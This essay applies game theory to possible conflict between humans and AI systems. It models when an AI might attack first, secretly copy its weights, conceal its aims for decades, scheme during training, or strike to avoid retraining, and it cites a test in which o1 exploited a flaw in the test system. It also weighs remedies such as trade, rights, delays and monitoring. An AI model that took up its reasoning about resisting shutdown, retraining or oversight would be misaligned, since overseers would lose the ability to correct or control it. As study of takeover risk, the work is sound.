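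Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each would rather have a share of the stag than a rabbit, but will chase a rabbit if he expects the others to leave.

For example, suppose humans and AIs each have half of a stake worth 1 per period. If both attack at once, each has an even chance of winning. If only one attacks, it has a 65% chance. War costs each side the equivalent of 0.2 per period. Each side's payoffs are then:

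| | Other side keeps the peace | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Attack | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Neither side would attack if it were sure of peace, and both would if they were sure of war. Let s be the amount by which striking first raises a side's chance of winning above even (here 0.15), c the cost of war to each side, and p the chance that the other side will attack. Attacking brings the advantage s whatever the other side does, but it adds the cost c only if there would otherwise have been peace. A side should therefore attack when s > (1−p)c, or

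p > 1 − s/c

In this example, each side should attack if it thinks the other is more than 25% likely to.

Fear can also spread from a few aggressive types to everyone else. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each side has some reluctance to attack, which is subtracted from its payoff if it attacks and is hidden from the other side. Suppose a side that strikes first has an 80% chance of winning, war again lowers each side's payoff by 0.2, and each side's reluctance is equally likely to be anything from 0.09 to 0.29. Only the 5% of types with a reluctance below 0.1 would attack an opponent they knew to be peaceful. But a 5% risk of being attacked is enough to make the next 5% attack out of fear. That raises the risk to 10%, and so on until every type attacks, even though they would all prefer mutual peace to the resulting war.

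The chain would stop if some types wouldn't fight even when certain of an attack. An AI with a strong enough aversion to violence would be one of these, but this would reassure humans only if they knew such AIs were common.

### When no bargain is stable

Fearon showed that a large enough first-strike advantage leaves no bargain that both sides would keep. Suppose a government and a group of AIs are dividing a network of data centres. The AIs have a 0.6 chance of winning the network if they strike first, and the government has a 0.7 chance if it does. Each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the network's value in a war. By attacking first, the AIs can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 of the value, and the government can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. These add up to 1.1, which is more than the whole network, so every division gives at least one side less than it could expect from attacking.

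In general, a stable bargain exists only if

chance of winning when first − chance when second ≤ combined costs of war

Here the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 0.2. If war reduced each side's payoff by 0.2 instead, the AIs would accept 0.4 and the government 0.5, and a bargain would be possible.

Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page, says that first-strike advantages rarely outweigh the costs of war, so preemptive wars are probably uncommon. But smaller advantages still narrow the range of possible bargains, which makes other kinds of war more likely. In the page's example, an advantage of 0.15 leaves a range only 0.05 wide, so a small disagreement about the odds of winning could rule out a settlement.

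The advantage of striking first might be unusually large in a conflict over control of AI, because a company can delete a model in seconds, after which it can't fight back. If a model had a 30% chance of escaping by acting first and a 1% chance once its operators had moved against it, the advantage would be 29 percentage points. An AI might therefore be under strong pressure to strike first even if it would probably lose.

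Patience makes this pressure worse if the costs of war are one-off. As with preventive war, a one-time loss of C is equivalent to losing (1−δ)C in every period. If war costs each side one period's output, the combined cost per period is 0.2 of that output when both have δ = 0.9, but only 0.02 when both have δ = 0.99. It is 0.11 if only the AI has δ = 0.99, so one very patient side can be enough to rule out a bargain.

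The stag hunt changes in the same way. The table shows how likely each side must think an attack is before it attacks, with s = 0.15 as before:

| δ | War costs two periods' output, once | War costs 0.2 in every period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 63% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.95 | attacks even if sure of peace | 25% |
| 0.99 | attacks even if sure of peace | 25% |

At δ = 0.95, the one-off loss is equivalent to only 0.1 per period, which is less than the advantage of striking first. Each side would therefore gain by attacking a peaceful opponent, and reassurance would no longer be enough to keep the peace.

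Lasting destruction is therefore a much better deterrent to patient sides. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, study countries that can end their spending on arms by going to war. In one example, two evenly matched countries each produce X per period, and the winner gets a share v of the loser's output while the rest is lost for good. They prefer peace as long as each spends less on arms than

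X(1−v)/2 + C(1−δ)/δ

If X = 100, v = 0.8 and C = 50, the lasting damage adds 10 to this limit at any value of δ. The one-off loss adds 5.6 at δ = 0.9 and only 0.5 at δ = 0.99.

### Attack or ignore

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that humans and AIs could face something worse than a stag hunt. They consider AIs whose goals partly conflict with humans' goals, and which have some chance of escaping human control but could also lose. The law treats such an AI as its developer's property. The developer has reason to delete or retrain it, because an AI with goals closer to the developer's would be more valuable. The AI therefore has reason to resist, and governments would probably take the developer's side. The developer gets most of the benefit of a shutdown but shares the risk of retaliation with everyone else the AI expects to intervene.

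In their game, each side either attacks or ignores the other. Attacks by humans include shutdown and retraining. Each side's attack aims to disempower the other permanently, because a half-measure would invite a counterattack. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

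Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein assume that a winner can use the loser's resources, that war destroys some of what the sides are fighting over, that attacking is better than defending, and that mutual attacks do the most damage.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack even though each would get three times as much if neither did. Salib and Goldstein accept that the situation might instead be a stag hunt, or a game of chicken, in which each side would rather give way than have both attack. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of the three to escape.

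Threats of punishment wouldn't help, they argue, because an AI that already expects deletion has little more to lose. A right not to be shut down might not help much either. In their example, humans grant this right but still make the AIs work for them. The AIs' payoff is 1,500 for obeying and 1,000 for fighting, so they obey, but they would fight if the payoff for obeying were 900. Humans also couldn't credibly promise to honour the right as AIs became more capable, because it benefits AIs mainly at humans' expense.

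### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them. Corporations, which also aren't human and have their own goals, already have these rights. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But courts can enforce ordinary deals, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. Each deal leaves both sides better off, and whichever side attacked would give up the gains from all later deals.

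In the matrix, peace becomes the best response to peace if trade adds more than 2,000 to each side's 3,000. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but reciprocal fear could still cause a war because attacking is still the best response to an attack. Larger gains from trade could make peace much safer, though they couldn't guarantee it. If trade raised the value of peace to 6,000, a side should attack if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to attack. If peace were worth 15,000, that threshold would be about 91%.

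A longer horizon strengthens this argument only if the gains from trade grow faster than the gains from conquest. Suppose peace without trade is worth 3 per period and a successful attack is worth 5. If trade adds a constant 1 per period, attacking is better at any discount factor δ. If trade adds nothing at first and its contribution then rises by 0.1 each period, peace is worth an average of 3.9 per period at δ = 0.9 and 12.9 at δ = 0.99, so only the more patient side would prefer it. This advantage would disappear if an AI could grow just as fast alone after winning.

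One objection is that the game has only two players. Salib and Goldstein reply that many copies of the first highly capable AI might act as one, which is plausible. It is harder to treat humans as a single player. Humanity might gain from trading with an AI while the company that owns it would gain more by retraining it. The rights would have to bind that company, which would lose valuable property. An AI might also trade peacefully with most people but fight the few who threatened it, and governments might then join the fight.

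Another objection concerns AIs much stronger than humans. Salib and Goldstein exclude AIs that could reliably overpower us, but they think humans could have something to sell for a long time because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can produce 1 of either. Each repair takes the AI as long as 10 designs, so both gain if the AI gives a person 5 designs in exchange for a repair. But this shows only that trading is better than not interacting. The AI might gain more by taking people's land and electricity, if it could use them to run more machines.

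The rights might also lack credibility, because a later legislature could repeal them. Salib and Goldstein answer that humans would keep honouring the rights because they benefited from the trade. This makes private law rights more credible than a bare right to exist, but only while future trade is worth more to humans than what they could seize.

Owning property could also make AIs stronger in a later conflict. Baliga and Sjöström call this kind of problem Ethelred's trap, after an English king who paid Danish invaders to go away. A series of small, short-term deals can sometimes avoid the trap, which is a reason to prefer many modest contracts to one large transfer.

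### Whether humans have to strike first

Saklakov makes a stronger claim about pre-emption. According to Theorem 2 in his preprint, no stable peace is possible if an AI loses nothing by confronting humans, because humans will realise this and shut the AI down before it can attack. If the AI would lose by confronting them, peace can be an equilibrium.

The argument depends on the AI's risk of shutdown staying the same even when humans trust it. If humans who trusted the AI never shut it down, it could only lose by fighting, as the earlier calculations with no shutdown risk showed. Trust and cooperation would then be best responses to each other, so a peaceful equilibrium would exist, although mutual attack might be another, as in a stag hunt.

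Operators sometimes need to correct or replace even an AI they trust. Under Saklakov's formula, if fighting has no other downside, peace is possible as long as the remaining risk of this is below ((1−δ)/δ)² per period. This threshold is about 1.2% at δ = 0.9, 0.01% at δ = 0.99 and one in a million at δ = 0.999. The theorem is therefore a fair warning only about very patient AIs that could take control with little loss.

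The theorem also claims too much when the AI would neither gain nor lose by fighting, because cooperation is then still one of its best responses to trust, though a slight change in the payoffs could change that. Even when the AI would gain by fighting trusting humans, it might do better to give in if it expects pre-emption. That depends on payoffs that Saklakov describes only in words such as "low".

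Saklakov is right that humans may attack an AI that doesn't want to fight. Suppose a peaceful AI is worth 100 to humans, shutting it down is worth 40, and a takeover is worth −900. They should shut it down if they think it is more than 6% likely to attack. Giving the AI peaceful goals won't prevent this if humans can't tell that it has them.

### Making it safer to wait

The most direct remedy is to make striking first less useful. In the stag hunt above, reducing s from 0.15 to 0.05 would raise the chance of attack each side could tolerate from 25% to 75%. Schelling (1960) argued in *The strategy of conflict* that a low limit on missiles could be dangerous if too few would survive a surprise attack to retaliate. Similarly, humans would have less to fear from an AI if hospitals and power grids could run without it. An AI would have less to fear if an independent body kept a copy of its weights,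 so that a hasty deletion wasn't final. But the copy would be a danger if someone stole it or ran it without proper safeguards.

Verification helps by letting each side show that it isn't preparing to attack. In the earlier example, 5% of types were aggressive and everyone ended up attacking. Baliga and Sjöström consider a version in which each side first decides openly whether to mobilise, and can attack only if it has mobilised. With the same numbers, only about 8% of types would mobilise, and the chance of war would fall from 100% to about 10%. Most types would risk staying unprepared because aggressive opponents are rare.

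This would be hard to arrange between an AI and its operators. The AI might prepare by secretly copying its weights to outside servers, while the operators might be able to act as soon as they decide to. The AI would have to accept monitoring good enough to find such copies, and the operators might have to give an outside body a veto over permanent deletion. Even non-binding talk can help. In some versions of Baliga and Sjöström's model, exchanging friendly messages is enough for the types most reluctant to fight to keep the peace, provided aggressive types are rare.

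Slower moves would give both sides time to check whether an attack was real. Schelling pointed out that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. He added that, for a given budget, reducing one error usually increases the other. If an AI could escape within ten minutes, its operators might have to shut it down at every suspicious sign. A compulsory delay before the AI could move its weights or gain access to new systems would let them investigate first. The AI would need a similar delay before operators could permanently delete or retrain it, though they could still pause it at once.

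Both sides could accept such rules without trusting each other or giving up their defences. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that a country could improve its military position by cooperating with its enemies against surprise attack. A patient AI would lose very little by accepting a delay of a few days. But without such a rule, its patience would give it no reason to wait if it expected its operators to delete it within minutes.

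## Incompatible goals and scarce resources

Two sides may want the same thing even if neither fears an attack and the balance of power is steady. An AI might want a region's electricity for computing while people want it for homes and hospitals, and any electricity one side uses is unavailable to the other.

Opposed goals don't cause a fight by themselves. In Fearon's bargaining model, each side wants the whole stake, yet both prefer some ways of dividing it to war. But the two sides' goals do determine how large a share each must get before it would rather settle than fight.

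Suppose a government and a group of AIs have an even chance of winning a war over a river valley and a power station. Each side values the pair at 100, so a war is worth 50 to each, minus the damage. If both sides value the two assets equally, taking one each is also worth 50, and peace is better only because it avoids the damage. But if the government values the valley at 80 and the power station at 20, and the AIs value them the other way round, each side can take the asset it prefers and get 80. An AI with strange goals may therefore be easier to satisfy than one that wants exactly what people want.

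### The price of peace

How much an agent would have to be offered to avoid conflict also depends on how much it values additional resources once it has some. An agent has linear utility if twice the resources are always worth twice as much to it. It has diminishing utility if each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

Suppose an agent has a chance q of winning everything and gets nothing if it loses. It will keep the peace if it is sure of a share s whose utility is at least q times the utility of the whole. With linear utility, s must be at least q, so an agent with a 50% chance of winning needs half of the stake. With square-root utility, √s must be at least q, so s must be at least q², and the same agent needs only a quarter. The table also includes an agent with increasing utility, which values a share at s²:

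| Chance of winning | Share needed, increasing utility (s²) | Share needed, linear utility | Share needed, square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

Patience does not affect this calculation if each option yields a constant amount in every period, because a higher δ then multiplies the values of the whole stake and a quarter of it by the same number. Patience affected the earlier decisions to fight because they involved one-off losses, a risk of shutdown or a changing balance of power. Without these factors, a very patient agent with square-root utility will settle for less than an impatient one with linear utility.

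In *Risk-Averse AIs*, the research organisation Forethought proposes training AIs to value each extra unit of money or computing power less than the last. Such an AI might prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If its utility were the square root of the money it received, it would take any sure payment above $25 over that gamble. Forethought argues that a company could then pay a misaligned AI not to rebel, while an AI with good goals would remain just as useful.

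The AI could accept a deal without trusting the company completely. Suppose it had a 10% chance of winning everything and thought the company was only 50% likely to keep its promise. If the AI had square-root utility, it would accept a promise of 4% of the stake. With linear utility, it would need a promise of 20%.

The proposal works less well for an AI that is likely to win. Even with square-root utility, an AI with a 99% chance of winning would demand 98% of the stake. Diminishing utility could also make small thefts more attractive. With square-root utility, the first 1% of the stake is worth a tenth as much as the whole, so an AI that owns nothing has a strong reason to steal a little. A company would probably have to start paying the AI before it had an opportunity to steal.

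Developers would also have to instil this preference reliably. In the comments on *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of the proposal's defenders was unsure whether training could do this reliably for superintelligent AIs, especially in situations very unlike their training. The defender thought the odds were somewhat better for less advanced AIs. Another commenter objected that people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than complicated evidence from an AI that had accepted a deal. A failed takeover would be a terrible way to learn of the danger, but paying AIs not to rebel could leave the public less aware of it.

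The worst case is an agent that values each additional unit of resources more than the last. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, a forum essay, argues that extreme agents of this kind are hard to trade with because they will accept any risk of ruin for a tiny chance of getting more. An agent with a long planning horizon could still have these preferences.

### Whether the two sides can divide control

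Humans and an AI can split electricity or money in any proportion, but authority over shutdown seems indivisible, because the operators either can switch the AI off without its consent or can't. If the stake is indivisible, an AI that would settle for a quarter of it may still fight, because nobody can offer it a partial share.

Suppose this authority is worth 1 to whichever side holds it and nothing to the other. With the same odds and losses from war as in the earlier data centre example, the government can expect 0.6 from fighting and the AIs can expect 0.2. Whichever side lacks the authority gets nothing and would do better to fight, so giving it to either side doesn't keep the peace.

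A side payment solves this problem. The government could keep the authority and give the AIs something else worth between 0.2 and 0.4, which would leave both sides better off than war. The payment has to keep its value to the AIs after a shutdown, so computing time would not work. But an AI that cares about the state of the world might accept a fund that would continue its project without it.

Authority over an AI consists of several powers, including pausing it, limiting its access, retraining it and deleting it. Operators might be free to pause it at any time but need an outside panel's approval to delete it. They might have full control during an emergency but have to justify their decisions at other times. Humans and the AI could also divide control by subject, with humans deciding which systems the AI may enter and the AI deciding how to do its work inside them.

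Retraining is probably the hardest power to share. Operators want to change an AI's goals precisely when those goals are bad, and the AI may see any change as losing everything. The operators could promise to devote some resources to its old goals after retraining it. An AI with square-root utility might accept quite a small amount if it believed the promise.

All of these arrangements depend on promises. Operators with access to the servers can ignore the panel, and an AI with secret copies elsewhere can ignore the pause. Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the problem with indivisible stakes is also one of commitment. Instead of fighting, the two sides in the example could hold a lottery that gave the government a 70% chance of getting the authority, the same as its chance of winning a war. Both would avoid the damage of war. But if the AIs lost the draw, they would have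 nothing and could still expect 0.2 from fighting, so they would have reason to fight.

McBride and Skaperdas treat indivisibility as a separate cause of conflict, but note that one of Powell's earlier models, which doesn't let the sides compensate each other, could allow compensation and still produce war. Making control divisible therefore removes one obstacle to a settlement, but the settlement must still hold when one side would gain by breaking it.

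### Fighting over resources that grow

Patience affects conflict much more when resources won today help a side win more tomorrow. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) found that under this condition, two sides waste more on conflict when they value the future more. They also waste more when resources can grow faster, when the sides start with more resources, and when fighting is more effective.

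*Exchange, raiding, and the shadow of the future* (Hausken, 2008) describes their model. Two sides each divide their resources between production and arms. They produce something jointly, and the side with more arms gets a larger share. The model has two periods, and each side's resources in the second are proportional to what it got in the first. McBride and Skaperdas note that the sides can't settle, so the model explains how hard they compete rather than whether they go to war.

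The following simplified version uses invented numbers. Each side starts with 20 units. If the two sides put x₁ and x₂ units into production, they jointly produce 2√(x₁x₂). If they put G₁ and G₂ units into arms, the first side's share of the output is

1/(1 + e^(−k(G₁−G₂)))

where k measures how effective arms are. Let k = 0.1. When the sides are evenly armed, one extra unit of arms then raises a side's share by about 2.5 percentage points.

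Suppose first that there is only one period. Without arms, the two sides would produce 40 units. One side could then gain 2.5% of 40, or 1 unit, by moving a unit from production to arms. It would lose only half a unit by doing so, because the other side would have received half of what that unit produced. Both sides therefore keep arming until joint output falls to 20, when the gain is also half a unit. Each side then uses 10 units for production and 10 for arms, and receives 10 instead of the 20 it would have had without arms.

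Now add a second period, in which each side starts with g times what it got in the first. As long as g is high enough for them to arm again in the second period, the amount that each side puts into production in the first is

1/(k(1 + δg/2))

With g = 3, the results are:

| δ | Production per side, first period | Arms per side, first period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 14.3 |
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 15.7 |
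| 0.99 | 4.0 | 16.0 |

A side that takes a larger share of the output gains an advantage in the next contest, because it becomes richer and the other side becomes poorer. Lower production doesn't change which side is stronger, because it makes both poorer by the same amount. So the more the sides care about the next contest, the more output they will sacrifice to enter it ahead.

The other three factors work in the same direction. At δ = 0.9, raising g from 2.5 to 3 cuts production from 4.7 to 4.3 units per side. If each side starts with 30 units instead of 20, it still puts only 4.3 into production and the extra 10 into arms, because an extra unit of production is worth no more than before. Doubling k, the effectiveness of arms, halves production.

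All four conditions could hold in a contest over AI. The parties might be rich and patient, computing power might grow quickly, and an advantage in it might be a very effective way to win more. Besides weapons, the waste could also come from humans spending heavily on monitoring and restrictions while the AI worked to get around them.

Even if the two sides can settle, they may again choose to fight because an armed peace uses up resources. In *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas calculate how destructive a war must be to deter them in a two-period model where the damage lasts for both periods. When fighting is as effective as the model allows, the sides prefer war if it would destroy less than about 14% of the resource at δ = 0.5, or 19% at δ = 0.9. When fighting is half as effective, these limits fall to about 8% and 11%, because an armed peace then uses fewer resources.

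Trade could reverse part of Skaperdas and Syropoulos's result. In Hausken's model, each side makes one good and wants both. It can attack the other's output, defend its own, or trade whatever it has defended. When the future matters more, both sides fight less and trade more in the first period. This supports Barnett's argument that an AI could do better by trading than by taking over.

But more patient sides in Hausken's model also fight more in the second period, when they are richer and have no later period to plan for. The share of possible gains they waste doesn't depend on their patience. For example, if attacking takes twice as many resources as defending and stolen goods keep their full value, each side gets 60% of what it could have had without fighting.

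Hausken's model also differs in that a side's later resources depend on what it produces rather than what it captures, so stealing doesn't directly make it stronger. He reports similar results when later resources depend on how well off a side was in the first period, which suggests that trade explains at least part of the difference. Still, an AI that steals computing power can immediately use it to get more, which is closer to the 1996 model.

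### Why early claims are valuable

Compounding makes early resources valuable even to an agent that has no rival. Suppose an agent can claim a resource that produces 1 unit in the first period, and that its output then grows at a constant rate. With linear utility, the claim is worth 1/(1−δ(1+r)), where r is the growth rate, as long as δ(1+r) is below 1:

| δ | No growth | 0.5% growth per period | 1% growth per period |
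|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10.5 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 10,000 |

Growth of 1% makes the claim only a tenth more valuable at δ = 0.9, but a hundred times as valuable at δ = 0.99. At the higher δ, growth almost exactly offsets discounting, so the agent gives nearly as much weight to distant periods as to the first. Patience may therefore make an agent much more eager to take land, chips or power stations before anyone else does.

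Diminishing utility greatly reduces this effect. If output grows by 1% per period, its square root grows by only about 0.5%, so an agent with δ = 0.99 and square-root utility values the claim at about 198 instead of 10,000. Growth must also slow eventually because resources are finite, and an agent that might be shut down has less reason to invest for the long run. Even so, a patient agent with linear utility will want resources early, and may want the same ones people are using.

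### Whether a vast universe leaves room for humans

Some people argue that scarcity won't cause much conflict in the long run, because the universe contains far more than humans could ever use. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* gives an economic version of this argument. When total resources are fixed, one side can gain only if the other loses. But if utility is logarithmic, so that doubling a small fortune is worth as much as doubling a large one, rapid growth makes this rivalry less important.

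For example, suppose that humans and AIs each have half of the world's resources and that peace would let the total grow a thousandfold. If they shared the growth equally, each would become a thousand times richer. Taking the other side's share too would only double that. Even if a defeated AI could keep what it has today, one with logarithmic utility would need about a 91% chance of winning to prefer an attack. With linear utility, it would need only about 50%, much as it would without any growth. So abundance alone is little reassurance about an AI that always values another unit of resources as much as the last.

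Distant resources may also be a poor substitute for nearby ones. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun is eight light-minutes away and contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. The next nearest star is about 4.25 light-years away. An AI that wanted to grow quickly would therefore have reason to start in the solar system, although it would lose little by waiting, compared with everything it could eventually reach.

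In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the argument from abundance, even though he accepts that sparing Earth would take few resources. Earth receives about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light, so superintelligent AIs that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't pay unless he wants to.

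Trade wouldn't necessarily save humans either. Yudkowsky notes that the argument from comparative advantage rests on the assumption that both parties will continue to exist. It doesn't establish that people can use Earth's sunlight to produce more of what an AI wants than the AI could produce with it. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than the cost of feeding them.

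Yudkowsky argues that developers won't settle for AIs that are satisfied with a little energy and then stop. They want AIs that persist with hard problems, so a company that built an easygoing AI would consider it a failure and build another. As an example of persistence, he describes a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the program and made it output the answer. This shows that an AI can be resourceful within a task, but it's weak evidence that an AI would want unlimited resources afterwards. His stronger argument is that if many AIs exist, one with unlimited wants is enough to use up what the others would have left.

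Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault leaves out the risk of taking what isn't given. Suppose humans offered an AI everything in the solar system except the sunlight that reaches Earth. Even if its utility were linear in resources, the AI should accept unless it thought its chance of losing a war was below about one in two billion, and few plans are that safe. If the AI cared about humans even slightly, that could be enough to make it leave Earth its sunlight, because it would be giving up so little. Yudkowsky would answer that the concern is what saves us, and that nobody knows how to create it reliably. He adds that an AI that did care could keep everyone alive on about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that falls on Earth, so our survival wouldn't depend on the solar system being large.

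The offer would be most attractive while humans could still resist. Once the AI controlled the rest of the solar system, its chance of losing might be below one in two billion, and it could take Earth's sunlight too. A patient AI could keep the agreement for centuries and then break it. With abundant resources, the AI would give up very little by settling, but once it had that much control, only some concern for humans, or a promise it couldn't break, would make it keep the agreement.

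## Whether to act now or wait, and how threat models depend on time pressure

The optimist's third premise is that waiting leads to a settlement rather than a later fight. This holds only if the AI has renounced fighting or its chance of winning never becomes high enough to make fighting worthwhile.

Waiting is also risky for the AI, because its developers may retrain it, replace it or discover its plans before it acts. So it has to decide when to fight as well as whether to, and its decision depends on how much time pressure it is under.

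### The best moment to attack

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. An agent can make one attempt to take control, at a time it chooses. Its chance of winning starts at zero and rises as AI systems become more capable and people rely on them more:

q(t) = 1 − e^(−kt)

Here t is the time in years, and k determines how fast the chance rises. At k = 0.1, the chance is about 10% after one year, 63% after ten and 95% after thirty.

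Discounting and the hazard both make a later victory worth less to the agent today. The agent discounts the future at a rate of r per year, which corresponds to a discount factor of δ = e^(−r), so r = 0.01 is almost the same as δ = 0.99. The hazard h is now a continuous rate, and h = 0.3 means a 26% chance each year that the agent loses its ability to act. If victory is worth V when it happens, a plan to attack at time t is worth this much today:

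V × e^(−(r+h)t) × (1 − e^(−kt))

The agent should wait for as long as its chance of winning is growing faster, in percentage terms, than the prize is shrinking. The two rates are equal at

t* = ln(1 + k/(r+h))/k

and the agent's chance of winning is then

q = k/(k+r+h)

The table uses k = 0.1. The last two columns treat all of the time pressure as hazard.

| r + h | Best time to attack | Chance of winning then | Chance the agent can still act | Overall chance of takeover |
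|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24 years | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 years | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 11 months | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

An agent under strong time pressure attacks sooner and usually loses. At r + h = 0.3, humans have a 32% chance of seeing a failed attempt, compared with 7% at r + h = 0.01. A patient agent stays peaceful for much longer but is far more likely to take control eventually.

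The agent never plans to wait longer than 1/(r + h) years, roughly its effective horizon, however fast its chances improve. But rapid AI progress makes a short horizon less reassuring. If k were 1 instead of 0.1, the agent with r + h = 0.3 would attack after 1.5 years, with a 77% chance of winning.

### When peace is worth more than the odds

The agent in this model gets nothing by keeping the peace, so it always plans to attack eventually. Suppose instead that continuing to cooperate is worth a fraction m of victory. The agent then gains by attacking only once its chance of winning exceeds m, and the best moment comes later, when

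q = (k + m(r+h))/(k+r+h)

With k = 0.1 and m = 0.4, the results are:

| r + h | Best time to attack | Chance of winning then | Chance the agent can still act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29 years | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 12 years | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 8 years | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 6 years | 0.45 | 0.002 |

At r + h = 0.3, the agent would have to wait eight years before its odds justified an attack, and its operators would probably replace it first. The overall chance of a takeover falls from 11% to 5%, and the chance of a failed attempt falls from 32% to 4%. Strong time pressure can therefore lead to an early attack or to no attack, depending on what the agent can get by cooperating.

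The same offer makes the patient agent wait five more years, but lowers the overall chance of a takeover only from 72% to 71%. An offer of this size can't deter an agent that expects to become almost certain of winning. But if human defences kept pace, so that its chance of winning levelled off at 35%, the agent would never attack, even without renouncing the option, because cooperating would always be worth more.

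A high hazard can also lower m, because the benefits of cooperating may end when the agent does. An offer that outlasts the agent, like the fund suggested earlier, avoids this.

Whether an agent acts now or waits also depends on its goals. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes a model that could either make about a dozen paperclips during training, before its developers noticed and changed it, or behave well in the hope of a takeover that would let it make 10^70. If it values every paperclip equally, even a very small chance of a takeover is worth more to it than the dozen. But if it mainly wants at least one paperclip to exist, it should make the dozen now, because it hardly cares about the spare paperclips it could make after a takeover or the chance to check its count.

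### What delay costs an agent with cosmic goals

An agent that cares about the long-run future of the universe could have a discount rate very close to zero. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) explains why such an agent would lose little by waiting, although the paper is about human choices, not AI.

Bostrom first argues that delaying space settlement would lose an enormous number of potential lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential human lives. If computers simulated people's minds instead, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second.

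But galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can influence last years or decades. A small change in the chance of ever settling the galaxies matters far more than a delay of that length. Bostrom calculates that reducing the risk of failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This is because, if the resources last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1% of them.

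In the stopping model, an agent that loses a billionth of the prize each year has a discount rate of r = 0.000000001. With k = 0.1 and no hazard, it would wait 184 years, until its chance of failure was about one in a hundred million. With a hazard of 0.01, it would wait only 24 years. Nearly all of the time pressure on such an agent comes from the chance that it loses its ability to act, so its timing depends much more on its operators than on its own values.

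Bostrom's conclusion depends on later benefits counting almost as much as earlier ones, though he notes that it still holds with some discounting. It also depends on who is supposed to benefit. If only people already alive matter, speed becomes important, because they may die before anyone can help them. An AI could have a similar reason to hurry. If it cared only about a hospital's current patients, waiting 184 years would defeat its purpose.

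### Concealment over decades

In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes how a hostile AI might use a long wait. It could make itself useful in power grids, banking, health care, telecommunications and supply chains, while subtly influencing policy and how people use resources. People would rely on it more and more because it was convenient and efficient, and by the time it took control openly, they would be too dependent to resist. Yampolskiy also considers sudden takeovers plausible, but thinks the debate about AI risk has concentrated on them and neglected this slower danger.

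He argues that decades might mean little to an AI because it could be functionally immortal. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a model's files can last indefinitely, but to carry out a decades-long plan it also has to keep running, keep its goals and keep its access to important systems. With k = 0.1, an agent plans to wait at least 20 years only if r + h is below about 0.016, so it must expect a less than 2% chance each year of losing its opportunity to act.

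Dependence would also change what the AI had to gain by attacking. If people relied on it too much to switch it off, it would face less risk of shutdown and have less reason to use force to prevent it. It might already have most of what it could get by attacking. The danger would be greatest if the AI wanted something people still refused to give it, such as the resources that keep them alive.

### Retraining and goal decay

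Retraining can put an agent under a lot of time pressure because it can change what the agent wants without shutting it down. A model might perform well in training so that its goals are less likely to be changed. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat more capable than humans, pursues coherent goals, understands its own training, and has learned by standard methods on varied, long real-world tasks.

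Good performance may not protect the model's goals, though. Carlsmith compares the model to an altruist who is offered billions of dollars by a trillionaire to stack bricks in a desert for a million years. The altruist plans to give the money away, but a machine adjusts the altruist's brain after each brick to improve the stacking, and the altruist might come out of the desert caring mainly about bricks. A schemer's goals could also drift for no particular reason. A schemer that wants paperclips performs as well in training as one that wants staples, so training could change one goal into the other without affecting performance.

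The forum essay *Can the AI afford to wait?* argues that an AI might be forced to act early by the risk that retraining will change its goals. It suggests that the AI would weigh the rate of this "goal decay" against the rate at which its chance of success was rising. In the stopping model, the rate of goal decay is added to r + h. Suppose an agent with r + h = 0.01 values a victory by its future self about 10% less for every year of retraining. It attacks after 6.5 years instead of 24, with a 48% chance of winning.

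An agent could accept a slight change in its goals in return for better odds of success, and the changed agent could then accept another. Each change would seem worthwhile at the time, but the agent that finally had good odds might not want what the original agent wanted. An agent that foresaw this would have another reason to act soon.

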